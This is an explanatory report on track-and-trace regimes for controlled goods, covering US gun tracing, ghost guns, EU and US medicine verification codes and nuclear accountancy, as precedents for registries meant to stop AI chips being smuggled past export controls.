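# Track-and-trace regimes for controlled goods as precedents for tracking AI chips

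## What does it take to track a controlled good, and why is this proposed for AI chips?

The law restricts the sale, possession, movement or use of controlled goods such as guns, medicines, uranium and exported missiles. Governments have set up ways of knowing where each of these goods is. Tracking means following an item as it moves from one holder to the next. Tracing means reconstructing how an item got to the place where the police or a customs officer found it. In recent years, researchers and policy groups have proposed track-and-trace regimes for AI chips, the high-end processors that data centres use to train or run AI models. An AI chip usually reaches its buyer on a board or inside a server.

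Proposals to track AI chips respond largely to American export controls. The US Commerce Department requires a licence to ship servers with advanced Nvidia chips to China but not to Malaysia or Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Some sales to China can get a licence, but a January 2026 rule requires the applicant to certify that the chips stay below set performance limits and that an independent laboratory will test them, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A server with more powerful chips can therefore be lawful in Malaysia but become contraband if it is moved to China.

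Diversion occurs when a good passes from a permitted holder or use to a forbidden one, and prosecutors have recently described several cases. In the Los Angeles case, prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, who owns a small computer company, of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024. One purchase order covered 27 servers with Nvidia's H100 chips, for about $7.6 million, and a packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors say an accomplice wrote to a Malaysian official soon afterwards that all 27 had gone on to China. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, over 130 servers (China Economic Review, *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026). These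 are accusations, and a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, whom American prosecutors charged in March 2026, has pleaded not guilty. But the think tank Center for a New American Security had already concluded in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine the controls significantly.

In the Lui case, the manufacturers saw paperwork that falsely named a customer in Southeast Asia as the final recipient. A chip registry would track chips beyond that first customer by recording which numbered chips each firm holds, and firms would have to update it whenever a chip changed hands.

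### Where the comparison with guns, cars and uranium comes from

*Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows* (Cullen, 2022), an early appeal for precedents posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2022, asked readers for historical cases of "stock and flow accounting", in which regulators know at any moment who possesses which numbered item and punish undeclared transfers. Cullen had already listed nuclear material and weapons components, firearms, some financial instruments, cars and real estate. For Cullen, a good analogy has five traits: the good is a physical object, it matters economically, it is dual-use (has both civilian and military uses), its owners must register their holdings and every transfer, and the law penalises those who fail to. These traits describe what a regime looks like but don't cover how well it works. Cullen admitted that many of the listed examples lack some of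 them. The one reply added chemical weapons and their ingredients.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral researcher at Harvard, pointed to a different trait, the small number of factories that can make AI chips. Shavit compared overseeing these factories with overseeing nuclear fuel production, where inspectors can keep cameras on the key machines. The comparison is plausible because in 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could make chips with fine enough features. This makes chip production a choke point, a stage with so few firms that whoever controls them controls the flow of goods. Shavit also noted that most AI chips go to data-centre operators, who can keep records and receive inspectors, because the chips are expensive and need a lot of power and cooling.

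A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, made the case for tracking AI chips to a wider audience. It cites fissile material, stock shares and cars as precedents, and argues that chips are suited to tracking because they are physical, made by very few companies, and already carry a number that is fairly hard to remove. The author thinks the technical problem is easy and expects coordination and incentives to be the difficult parts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) discusses the risk of "ghost chips" by analogy with ghost guns, which are privately made firearms with no serial number. It considers ghost chips unlikely because a modern chip factory is hard to build in secret. It is more concerned about what a corrupt or oppressive government might do with the tracking records.

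*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, 2024), a report for the research group Convergence Analysis, is the fullest look at legal precedent from these years. Cheng calls the subject "widely discussed, but little researched" and draws on export law, specifically the American arms-traffic regulations and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to certain goods that foreign firms make with American technology. Registering chips at manufacture seems feasible to Cheng because only two or three American vendors would have to comply, and Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market. For later sales, however, Cheng found no American precedent for making two foreign organisations report a transfer between themselves, and expected allies to resent the attempt.

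Later writers mostly compare chip tracking to nuclear controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the comparison in its title (the IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the NPT is the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a chip registry as "analogous to nuclear material accountancy". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is more cautious. It compares chip tracking to the tracking of satellite ownership, then lists what makes chips harder to track: factories make millions a year, anyone can carry them, and they have many civilian uses.

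The trait these writers rely on most is the small number of producers, which helps only when a chip is made. Every step described in the Lui indictment happened after the chips were made.

### Five parts of a regime

Suppose a factory finishes a chip and gives it a unique identifier, the number 4417. (Giving every item its own number is called serialization; a batch number would cover thousands of chips.) The maker enters 4417 in the registry and sells the chip to a server builder, which sells the finished server to a cloud company in Malaysia. The parties report each transfer, so the registry holds a chain of custody, the documented sequence of holders from maker to current user. A year later, an inspector opens a rack in Malaysia and finds 4417 in the location listed in the registry. If the chip were missing, the cloud company would have to explain why and might be fined.

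Without the identifier, the inspector can still count chips but cannot tell chip 4417 from any other of its model, so the company can sell it and borrow one from a neighbour for the day of the visit. Most manufacturers already number their chips, but those numbers can be copied. Sastry and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a physical identifier can be added cheaply. *OHGOOD a coordination body for compute governance*, a design for an international chip register, suggests a small tamper-resistant component that holds a secret key and signs data with it. Such a component costs under a dollar when bought separately, while an AI chip costs $40,000 or more. However, the component would have to be on the same piece of silicon as the AI chip, or a smuggler could move it to another one.

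A customs officer who finds a chip in a crate can learn nothing useful from its serial number without a record to check it against. An incomplete record is nearly as bad as none, because it can't show that a chip is missing if the chip was never entered. Shavit would therefore start the count inside the factory and follow the unfinished silicon through cutting and packaging.

If holders have no duty to report transfers, a register that starts out accurate becomes less so with each resale. In the *OHGOOD* design, the buyer must confirm each transfer, because otherwise a seller could claim to have passed on a chip that it had kept or sold elsewhere. The register also has to cover rentals, because the firm that trains a model on a chip is often not the firm that owns it. Under Shavit's rule, if a chip disappears during production, the most recent holder is responsible.

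A regime without physical checks relies entirely on declarations, which can be false, as alleged in the Lui indictment. Inspectors also have to read the chips' identifiers, not just look at the hardware. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the accused used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector, according to *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026). Inspectors can check a sample instead of every chip. If a site declares 10,000 chips and 100 are missing, an inspector who checks 300 of the declared chips at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. CNAS (2024) therefore recommends a registry combined with random inspections. Remote checks might replace some visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes servers that send a signal to a chip and estimate its location from the delay in the reply, though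 it is unclear whether current chips are secure enough for this.

Finally, a tracking regime needs penalties, because without them an inspector who finds a chip missing can only record it. China's long record of acquiring restricted American technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties, according to CNAS, and a fine is hard to collect from a third-country reseller that has since dissolved. The *OHGOOD* design proposes a deposit of, for example, 5 per cent of the chip's cost, which the current owner gets back in five yearly instalments. An owner who stops claiming them draws attention. But the deposit on a $40,000 chip is $2,000, and a smuggler who earns more than that on the sale can afford to abandon it. Cheng considers a heavier penalty, which is to cut an offender off from American supply chains altogether.

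### Four aims that need different designs

Regimes with the same five parts can serve quite different purposes, and a precedent for one purpose may be a poor guide to another.

Some regimes exist to keep fakes off the market. A pharmacist scans a pack of tablets to check whether the maker issued its number and whether someone has already used that number. The regulator can rely on the scan because the pharmacist does not want to sell a fake, and neither needs to know who held the pack before.

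Keeping real goods inside a controlled system is harder than keeping fakes out, because the holder may lie. A smuggled H100 is genuine and would pass any authenticity test, so the regime must instead detect that a chip is missing from where it should be, such as Malaysia. It must also check repeatedly, since a chip that was in its rack in March can leave in April. Forgery still matters, because a smuggler can send the real chip to a customer in China and show the inspector a fake.

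A third aim is to find out who let an item leave legal hands. This can be fairly cheap, because it takes only an identifier and old sales records that nobody needs to consult until an item is recovered. Police recover guns at crime scenes, but American authorities are unlikely to recover a chip in use in a Chinese data centre. Tracing would therefore help mainly with shipments that customs officers seize on the way.

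The most demanding aim is to prove that nothing is missing. That takes a complete opening inventory, a reliable count of production and an explanation for every loss. Nuclear inspectors use material accountancy, which means measuring what enters a site, what leaves and what remains, so that any loss appears as a discrepancy. Inspectors must then use the absence of a discrepancy as evidence that nothing is missing, whereas under the second aim they can simply move on when they find nothing wrong. That evidence is only as reliable as the inventory it is based on.

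American chip controls have the second aim. The registry that Sastry and colleagues describe would add the third, as auditors would use it to detect diversion and assign liability for it. Proposals for AI treaties have the fourth, because rival states would have to convince each other that they have no secret stockpiles. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) address this aim in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, and cite both the IAEA's nuclear records and the American law on tracing prescription drugs as precedents for tracking chips. The nuclear precedent fits their purpose, but the drug law exists largely to keep counterfeit and otherwise harmful medicines away from patients. Even if the drug law succeeded completely, it would be weak evidence that a registry can stop willing sellers from diverting genuine chips.

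### Coverage, leakage and false alerts

Any such regime can be judged by its coverage, leakage and false alerts. Coverage is the share of existing items that the regime records or checks. Leakage is the share of items that are diverted or otherwise escape, whether or not anyone notices. False alerts are warnings about items that are in order.

In a hypothetical world with 100,000 AI chips, 80,000 are in a registry. Smugglers divert 1,000 chips, and they prefer unregistered ones. The authorities check every registered chip with a method that flags 90 per cent of those diverted and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

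| | In the registry | Outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Diverted | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Diverted and noticed | 360 | 0 | 360 |
| False alerts | 796 | 0 | 796 |

Coverage is 80 per cent and leakage is 1 per cent. The authorities see 1,156 alerts, more than two thirds of which concern chips that never moved. After ruling out these false alerts, they know of 360 diverted chips. If they assume there are no others, they will report leakage of 0.36 per cent, about a third of the true rate. A perfect detection method would find only 40 more. Registering the 20,000 unregistered chips and keeping the current detection method would find 540 more, but would also produce about 200 extra false alerts.

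Any system for tracking AI chips would start with many chips untracked, because manufacturers have already sold so many. Wasil and colleagues call this the problem of legacy hardware, and *The Closing Window* (2026) urges states to find existing stockpiles, at home and abroad, before untracked hardware spreads further. Shavit would exempt individual buyers as long as they hold only a small fraction of the chips. This would spare private individuals considerable intrusion, but it would also give smugglers a reason to buy in small lots. The *OHGOOD* design offers a practical reason to include borderline chip models from the start, since a regulator can remove a chip from the register at any time but would have to search for one that was never registered.

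## What can a serial number reveal after a gun has been recovered?

American police can often use a gun's serial number to find out who first bought it. Federal law forbids a central registry of guns and their owners, so the police rely on sales records that dealers keep.

### From the serial number to the first buyer

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires licensed manufacturers and importers to mark each gun with a serial number, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The number goes on the frame or receiver, the main structural part. Licensed firms must log every gun they receive or pass on. When a dealer sells a gun to a member of the public, the buyer fills in federal Form 4473 and the dealer runs a background check. The dealer keeps the form instead of sending it to the government.

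Congress has deliberately kept these records scattered. From fiscal year 1979, its annual spending laws barred the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) from spending money to centralise dealers' records. In 1986 the Firearms Owners' Protection Act prohibited a registry of guns, gun owners or gun transactions, as ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026) recounts.

To trace a gun, investigators have to follow it from one firm's records to the next. Suppose police in Ohio find a pistol in a robbery suspect's car. They send its description and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center, which accepts requests only for genuine criminal investigations. The centre asks the manufacturer where the pistol went. The manufacturer finds a wholesaler listed in its log, the wholesaler finds a shop in Kentucky listed in its own, and the shop finds the form with the buyer's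 name and address.

In a fact sheet, ATF (2026) says that tracing a gun often takes only hours. Its example is the 2022 parade shooting in Highland Park, Illinois, where the gunman left his gun behind. The trace led police to Robert Crimo III, whom they had not suspected, and they arrested him the same day. The case was ideal for tracing because the buyer was also the gunman.

If the shop has closed for good, its records should be at the tracing centre, because a licensed firm must send them there within 30 days of closing. The centre scans them, and in June 2025 it held about 1.3 billion images. Staff cannot search these images by an owner's name, and no software reads the text in them. ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* reports that 46 per cent of traces requested in 2022 and 2023 relied on closed dealers' records. Chip resellers also go out of business, so a chip regime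 that left records with sellers would need a similar archive.

### What happens after the first sale

ATF's *Final Recommendations* explains that under federal law, an owner who is not in the business of selling guns can sell one without Form 4473 or a background check, although some states require more. After such a sale, a trace still leads to the earlier buyer. The police have to ask that person who got the gun next, and may have to ask several later owners the same thing. The gun enters the records again only if it returns to a licensed firm. Pawnbrokers, who need a licence, had sold 23 per cent of the guns that ATF traced to a buyer between 2017 and 2023.

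The Biden administration tried to narrow this gap in 2024 with a rule defining when a person who sells guns counts as a dealer. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down in 2026, after the Justice Department dropped its appeal (The Lion's *Biden-era gun rule bites the dust in federal court*).

The record can also be wrong from the start. In a straw purchase, someone who can pass the background check buys a gun for another person but tells the dealer it is for their own use. The serial number is genuine and the paperwork looks complete. Prosecutors allege something similar in the Lui case. Congress made straw purchasing and gun trafficking specific federal crimes only in 2022. Before that, prosecutors usually had to charge something else, such as lying to the dealer, according to ATF's *Introduction and Methodology*.

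Investigators can still find straw buyers by comparing many traces. ATF considers it a possible sign of trafficking when a gun is recovered less than three years after its last known sale by a licensed firm. The median time between sale and recovery fell from 4.2 years in 2017 to 2.1 in 2021, then rose to 2.9 in 2023. In Atlanta, a dealer reported young men paying cash for military-style guns in bulk. ATF traced about 116 guns, which led to more dealers and straw buyers, and eventually to a group smuggling guns into Mexico. Prosecutors charged nine people. Of the 9,708 trafficking investigations ATF studied for 2017 to 2021, 1,705 began directly with a review of trace data.

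If a gun was stolen, the trace ends with the victim. Nearly 1.1 million guns were reported stolen between 2019 and 2023, and private citizens accounted for 95 per cent of the reports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces ATF's Publication of Final Volume of National Firearms Commerce* (2025). Federal law does not require private owners to report a theft, so the true number is probably higher.

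### One hundred recovered guns

ATF's published success rates for tracing have different denominators. Police sent 1,036,680 trace requests for guns recovered in the United States in 2022 and 2023, and ATF found a buyer for just under 80 per cent of them. In nearly 56 per cent of the cases with an identified buyer, someone else had the gun when police recovered it. That figure has to be multiplied by the 80 per cent to give a share of all requests.

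| Result of the trace | Guns out of 100 |
|---|---|
| ATF finds no buyer | 20 |
| ATF finds a buyer, but someone else had the gun | 44 |
| ATF finds a buyer, but the possessor is unknown | 25 |
| ATF finds a buyer, who still had the gun | 10 |

(Rounding accounts for the missing gun.)

Police learn a buyer's name for about 80 of the 100 guns, but only about 10 are known to have still been with that buyer. At least 44 had changed hands after the last recorded sale. The Justice Department's announcement wrongly applies the 56 per cent to all of the nearly 1.3 million trace requests from those two years. The correct share is about 36 per cent.

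The 46 per cent for closed dealers' records is a share of that larger total, which includes requests from abroad and guns that police recovered in earlier years. If the rate is similar for recent American recoveries, about 46 of the 100 traces would need those records. ATF does not break the figure down by result, so it is unclear how many of the 46 belong in each row of the table.

ATF says in its fact sheet that roughly 75 per cent of requests produce a lead police can use. Almost the same share of traces found a buyer in the 2024 fiscal year (464,325 of 614,995), so ATF seems to count any named buyer as a lead, including one who sold the gun years ago or had it stolen. Foreign requests probably explain much of the difference between 75 and 80 per cent. Only 36 per cent of traces of guns recovered in Mexico in 2022 and 2023 reached an American buyer, according to Dettelbach's *Foreword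 by ATF Director Dettelbach*.

A lead also does not always result in a solved crime. The fact sheet says that traces are critical in solving "thousands of crimes per year", but gives no exact number. If that means fewer than 10,000, it is at most about 2 per cent of the leads. This comparison slightly understates the value of tracing, since police also trace guns when they already have a suspect, and one trace can help a trafficking case years later. But ATF's figures cannot show how many of these crimes the police would have solved without a trace.

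Trace data also cannot show what share of all guns reaches criminals (the regime's leakage, in the terms used for chips above), although they record its successes fairly well. Police can trace only the guns they recover, and they do not trace all of them. By August 2024 about 55 per cent of American law enforcement agencies had signed up for eTrace, ATF's online tracing system, and only twelve states and the District of Columbia required police to trace every recovered crime gun. ATF warns in its *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)* (2024) that traced guns are not a random sample of the guns that criminals use.

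### Guns without serial numbers

A trace cannot begin if the gun has no serial number. Federal law lets people make guns for their own use without marking them, and firms have sold kits of parts for making them. These privately made guns are called "ghost guns", which is where the term "ghost chips" comes from.

Police reported 92,702 suspected privately made guns between 2017 and 2023, and the annual number rose from 1,629 to 27,490. The Justice Department links nearly 1,700 of the guns to homicides. These guns made up 3.1 per cent of all guns submitted for tracing in those years, and their share rose from about 0.5 per cent in 2017 to about 5.3 per cent in 2023. The gun-control group Everytown (2026) puts them at 4 per cent of traced crime guns, which is right only if the total leaves out guns that ATF could not trace to a buyer.

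ATF responded with a rule that took effect in August 2022. It treats a kit as a firearm if the buyer can readily turn it into a working gun, and applies the same test to partly finished frames and receivers. Commercial makers of these products must get a licence and add serial numbers, and buyers must pass a background check. A licensed dealer who takes in an unmarked gun must mark it within seven days, or before selling it if that is sooner. People who make a gun for themselves still don't have to mark it.

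It is hard to tell whether the rule has worked, because the Justice Department's count ends in 2023, the first full year under the rule, and the guns recovered that year could include many that people had made earlier. A high count in 2023 doesn't prove that the rule failed. A later fall would be better evidence of the rule's effect, if police kept reporting these guns at the same rate.

The rule has also faced legal challenges for most of its existence. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, decided in March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two, holding that the Gun Control Act allows ATF to regulate at least some kits and unfinished parts. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that people name a weapon by its intended function, so an unfinished one can still count if its function is obvious. He also noted that the Act expressly covers starter guns, and that some kits take no more effort to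 turn into working firearms. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that a kit is not a weapon and that the ordinary meaning of "frame or receiver" excludes things that someone could merely convert into one. The majority left open whether particular products fall outside the Act.

A second lawsuit raised constitutional objections that the first had not. On 17 August 2026 Judge Reed O'Connor, a federal district judge in Texas, held that the rule violates the Second Amendment right to bear arms and is too vague to give people fair notice of what is illegal. His order protects only the manufacturer Defense Distributed and, for some of that company's products, members of the Second Amendment Foundation (The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026)). Even the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, which welcomed the decision, acknowledges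 that it does not invalidate the rule nationwide (NRA-ILA's *SCOTUS Statutory Ruling Not the Final Word on Biden-Era “Frame or Receiver” Rule* (2026)).

Everyone else therefore remained bound by the rule, and the government could appeal (Clements, 2026, *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era ‘ghost gun’ restrictions*). The Justice Department had defended the rule in court, and a lawyer at Everytown's legal arm said he expected a prompt appeal. The constitutional argument has since succeeded in Delaware too, where a federal judge struck down the state's ban on possessing untraceable guns, according to The Western Journal's *Trump-Appointed Judge Slaps Down Delaware's 'Ghost Gun' Ban as Unconstitutional*. If higher courts agree with these judges, a clearer law would not be enough to close the gap.

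### Privacy and the age of records

The 2022 rule also requires licensed firms to keep their sales records until they close. From 1985 until then, dealers could destroy them after 20 years. In May 2026 ATF proposed bringing back a time limit, of either 20 or 30 years, which would also apply to the closed dealers' records in its own archive. The proposal is part of a larger package that would also make it easier for dealers to keep electronic records, according to the law firm Wiley's *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction* (2026).

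The privacy argument for a limit is that enough sales records in one place amount to a registry, whatever the government calls it. Gun Owners of America, a gun-rights group, makes this argument in Bearing Arms' *GOA Argues ATF's Record Rules Barely a Good Start* (2026) and considers even the proposed limits inadequate. Opponents of registries commonly fear that a future government could use a list of owners to confiscate guns. A ban on searching by name would not reassure them much, since a later government could lift it and make the stored images searchable. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would require ATF to destroy all the records it holds from closed dealers.

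ATF answers the charge that it already runs a registry by pointing to the ban on searching by name and to a 2016 Government Accountability Office audit, which found that the imaging system complied with the law. However, the audit's title includes the finding that ATF "did not always comply" with the spending restriction. For investigators, the main argument for keeping the archive is that old records still solve cases. Everytown's *Comment on Proposed Rule on “Firearm Records Retention Periods”* (2026) opposes the limit on that ground.

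In the 2024 fiscal year, 49,920 of ATF's 464,325 successful traces used records more than 20 years old, and 29,377 used records more than 30 years old. A 20-year limit would therefore put at risk the records behind about 11% of successful traces, and a 30-year limit would do so for about 6%. The proposal says in one place that choosing 30 years over 20 would save almost 10,000 traces a year, but its tables give a difference of 20,543.

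ATF nevertheless concludes that a limit would not significantly affect tracing. It notes that only 0.26 per cent of traces in the 2021 fiscal year failed because a dealer had destroyed records more than 20 years old. That figure is a poor guide to the effect of the new limit, which would also apply to the closed dealers' records in ATF's own archive. ATF was keeping those records indefinitely at the time. In 2024, 48,319 traces used closed dealers' records more than 20 years old, which suggests that nearly all the old records useful for tracing are in that archive.

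The loss would be smaller because the time limit on archived records would start when ATF received them, not when the dealer sold the gun, so some older records would survive. The lost records would also tend to be less useful, since an old gun has had more time to change hands. A first buyer from 1995 is less likely to lead to the current holder than one from last year.

The savings for dealers are even less clear. ATF expects dealers to benefit but says the amount is difficult to quantify, and its fact sheet gives neither a budget for the tracing centre nor a cost per trace. The archive was receiving about 6.8 million records a month in 2025, so its upkeep can't be trivial. Without a figure for that upkeep, nobody can calculate what it costs to preserve each of the 49,920 traces.

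Under the proposal, the only records to remain permanent would be those of how manufacturers and importers made or acquired their guns. These rarely name a private owner, so they raise few privacy objections. They can show when a gun was made and which firm put it on the market, but the police can't use them to work out whom to question.

A central registry of first sales would make traces faster and keep the records available after a shop closes. It would still lead to the wrong person for the 44% of guns that had passed to someone else. Tracing those guns would require a law making private owners report every resale, which would give the government the list of current gun owners that Congress banned in 1986.

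## Does scanning every pack keep falsified medicines out of pharmacies?

Scanning has caught some falsified medicines in Europe, but nobody knows how many it misses. European pharmacists are supposed to scan every pack of prescription medicine before the patient gets it, whereas police look up a gun's serial number after a crime. American law also requires a code on each pack, but the code's main use is to link the sales records of successive owners.

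Under EU law, a medicine is falsified if it comes with false information about what it is, who made it or how it reached the seller. Real tablets with forged sales records therefore count as falsified.

### One pack under two laws

The EU's Falsified Medicines Directive dates from 2011, and its detailed rules on pack codes took effect in February 2019. When a factory in the EU packs a prescription diabetes medicine, for example, the manufacturer prints a two-dimensional barcode with a unique identifier on the pack and adds an anti-tampering device, such as a seal. The company licensed to sell the medicine uploads the code to a European hub, which is linked to national databases.

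A wholesaler who buys the pack directly from the manufacturer doesn't have to scan it, but the pharmacist does. If the database lists the code as active, the pharmacist dispenses the pack and cancels the code, a step known in the rules as decommissioning. Any later attempt to verify that code, on the same pack or on a copy, will fail and raise an alert.

The system may have no record of a pack between the factory and the pharmacy. The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024) confirms that the system does not show where packs are and was never meant to. Manufacturers would like to turn it into a tracking system, as would some national regulators, who hope to spot shortages. Regulators also struggle to follow a suspicious pack abroad. The rules provide for a full audit trail, but in practice regulators cannot get one immediately.

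In the United States, the same pack would fall under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013. Its identifier combines a product code, a serial number, a lot number and an expiry date. When the manufacturer sells the pack to a wholesaler, it also sends an electronic record of the sale that includes the identifier, and the wholesaler sends a similar record to the pharmacy. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *DSCSA Exemptions from Section 582(g)(1) and Other Requirements of the FD&C Act* (2024) that if officials suspect a problem, the firms must promptly gather the records of every sale back to the manufacturer.

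American pharmacies have to verify identifiers when they investigate suspect packs, and wholesalers have to do so before reselling returned packs. But no one has to cancel a pack's identifier when a patient receives the medicine.

Only the American design can show who owned a pack between the factory and the pharmacy. It resembles a gun trace with electronic records. A trace gives the owner's name only when someone requests it, and the name is not always enough to find the pack. Until November 2023, each seller had to pass on the history of earlier sales along with the record of its own. Buyers now get only the record of their own purchase, and anyone who wants earlier records must request them from other firms.

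### Codes that stay active

In September 2023, pharmacists and hospitals in the EU system broke EU law by failing to cancel the codes on 26 per cent of the packs they dispensed. By December 2025 that share had fallen to about 10 per cent, according to Queirós in *EMVO and EMVS Update*. EMVO, the European Medicines Verification Organisation, is the industry-run body that manages the system. Its general manager puts the total at 10 billion packs a year (Mjaanes, 2025, *European Medicines Verification Organisation*), so 10 per cent would be about a billion.

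If a pharmacist dispenses a pack without scanning it, nobody has checked whether it is genuine. Its code also stays active, so a forger who finds the empty box can copy the code onto a fake that will pass a scan. The code can stay active even when staff scan the pack. Mac Namee's *FMD in Ireland* reports that Irish staff sometimes dispense with their software in "verify" mode, which checks the pack but doesn't cancel its code.

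Some pharmacists admit skipping the scan because it sets off many alerts that may be false, and these alerts delay them and annoy patients. Hospital pharmacies handle so many packs that they consider it too burdensome to scan each one. An EU expert group suggested in 2018 that a single code could cover a batch of packs with the same content and origin.

The Commission also blames the many pharmacies that had not connected to the system, but its own table for March 2024 lists only six, against more than 116,000 connected ones. About one in ten hospitals and similar institutions were unconnected. By then, most of the uncancelled packs must have come from places that could have cancelled them.

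### Why nearly every alert is false

In the system's early phase, about 3 per cent of scans produced false alerts, according to the trade article *Track & Trace*. EMVO said at the time that false alerts had to fall at least 100-fold before regulators could require pharmacists to hold back every pack that triggered an alert. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reported EMVO's warning that enforcing the rule at the 3 per cent rate could leave up to 2,000 products in short supply.

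By December 2025 the alert rate had fallen almost 40-fold to 0.08 per cent, still above EMVO's target of less than 0.05 per cent. Queirós does not say whether this is a share of packs or of scans. The difference matters because the system handles about 14 billion transactions a year, and some packs are scanned more than once.

| Alert rate | Alerts a year if the rate is per pack (10 billion) | Alerts a year if the rate is per scan (14 billion) |
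|---|---|---|
| 0.08 per cent (December 2025) | 8 million | 11.2 million |
| 0.05 per cent (upper limit of the target) | 5 million | 7 million |

The alert rate is more likely to be per scan. The early figure of 3 per cent was a share of scans, and the Finnish verification body, Fimvo (2026), counts alerts per verification. Mac Namee puts the Irish rate at one alert per 2,000 packs scanned. The estimate of 11.2 million may be somewhat high because it assumes every transaction is a scan.

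Confirmed falsifications are far rarer. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) knew of 11 between 2019 and the Commission's report in July 2024. One case can involve many packs. If each had involved 1,000 packs and every pack had triggered an alert, there would have been 11,000 true alerts in about five years, or 2,200 a year. About one in 5,000 of the 11.2 million yearly alerts would then concern a falsified pack. If EMVO met its target, the figure would still be about one in 3,200.

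Most alerts are false, even though 99.92 per cent of scans raise no alert, because falsified packs are so rare. In this example, they account for about one scan in 6 million. False alerts would have to be equally rare for half of all alerts to be true.

Many false alerts have ordinary causes. A company may upload the wrong data, or a scanner may misread the code. A hospital may cancel a pack's code on delivery, as the law allows, and then lend the pack to a pharmacy, where a second scan sets off an alert. A pharmacy can reactivate a code it has cancelled, but only within ten days. Staff who have seen many alerts like these may well assume the next one is harmless too.

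For years, many countries accepted that assumption. During stabilisation periods, pharmacists could dispense a pack despite an alert if they had carefully examined the packaging. Six member states still allowed this in March 2024. Ireland stopped in May 2022, and its pharmacists must now keep any pack that triggers an alert until someone has found the cause and ruled out falsification. Holding these packs is practical only if alerts are rare. In April 2023, 60 per cent of Irish pharmacies had no alerts, and another 20 per cent had at most one.

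Finland's alert rate was even lower, at about 0.01 per cent in 2025. With some 450,000 verifications on a typical weekday, that comes to about 45 alerts a day nationwide, few enough for a small team to investigate each one. Much of the European average therefore comes from data errors and working habits that other countries could also correct.

### Copied codes on Ozempic pens

In October 2023, the European Medicines Agency warned that wholesalers in the EU and the UK had received falsified pens of the diabetes medicine Ozempic. The pens came from wholesalers in Austria and Germany. They carried batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers from genuine packs, so their codes would have matched a list of numbers issued by the manufacturer.

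The scans still raised alerts because the codes were inactive. ANSM's *L'EMA alerte sur la circulation de stylos Ozempic falsifiés* (2023), a notice from the French medicines regulator, says they had already been decommissioned. EDQM's *OMCL confirms falsification of Ozempic® batches* reports that an official laboratory later found insulin glulisine in suspect pens instead of semaglutide, Ozempic's active substance. Insulin glulisine acts quickly and can cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar.

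EMA found no evidence that legal pharmacies had dispensed any of the falsified Ozempic pens. That is a success for the system, but the pens had already passed through several wholesalers. MHRA's *Falsified Ozempic (semaglutide) pens identified at two wholesalers in the UK* (2023) reports that two British wholesalers had bought them from legitimate suppliers. MHRA said it had accounted for all of them. German and Austrian regulators faulted the wholesalers in their own countries for not following required procedures, including security measures.

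The forgers might have done better with codes that nobody had cancelled. At the September 2023 rate, about one in four dispensed packs still had an active code, so a forger who copied the code of a random dispensed pack would have had about a one in four chance of getting past the first scan. With ten different codes copied this way, the chance of avoiding any alert would have been about one in 700,000.

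This calculation assumes that uncancelled codes are spread evenly, but some pharmacies and hospitals cancel far fewer codes than others. A forger who collected empty packs from one of those would have better odds. Copying one active code onto many packs would not work for long, because the first pharmacist to dispense one of them would cancel the code for all the rest. Any later scan of that code would raise an alert, even if the pack was genuine.

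### What eleven cases can show

The Commission concluded in 2024 that it was "currently not possible to make a complete and firm assessment" of the rules' impact. It cited the uncancelled packs, the false alerts and poor records of falsification. Before the rules, neither EMA nor the national regulators monitored falsification consistently. The 30 potential cases EMA logged between 2011 and 2016 are hard to compare with the 11 later ones, because the earlier cases were only suspected and the later ones are confirmed.

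The 11 cases also cover only medicines with a single EU-wide approval. National regulators handle the rest, and they differ in what they count as a confirmed case. Nobody collects all their cases in one place.

Most known falsifications turned up outside the legal supply chain, often on unauthorised websites, where pharmacists don't scan packs. All the national regulators that answered the Commission's survey thought the legal supply chain in their region had been safe before the rules existed. One would therefore expect a low number of cases since 2019 whether or not scanning works.

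The Commission still claims that the rules have made it harder to get illegal products into the legal supply chain. This is plausible, since a forger now needs an active code for each pack and has to imitate or repair the seal. But the Commission gives no estimate of how many forgers this has deterred, and it acknowledges that some falsified packs may have gone unnoticed.

### America's long timetable

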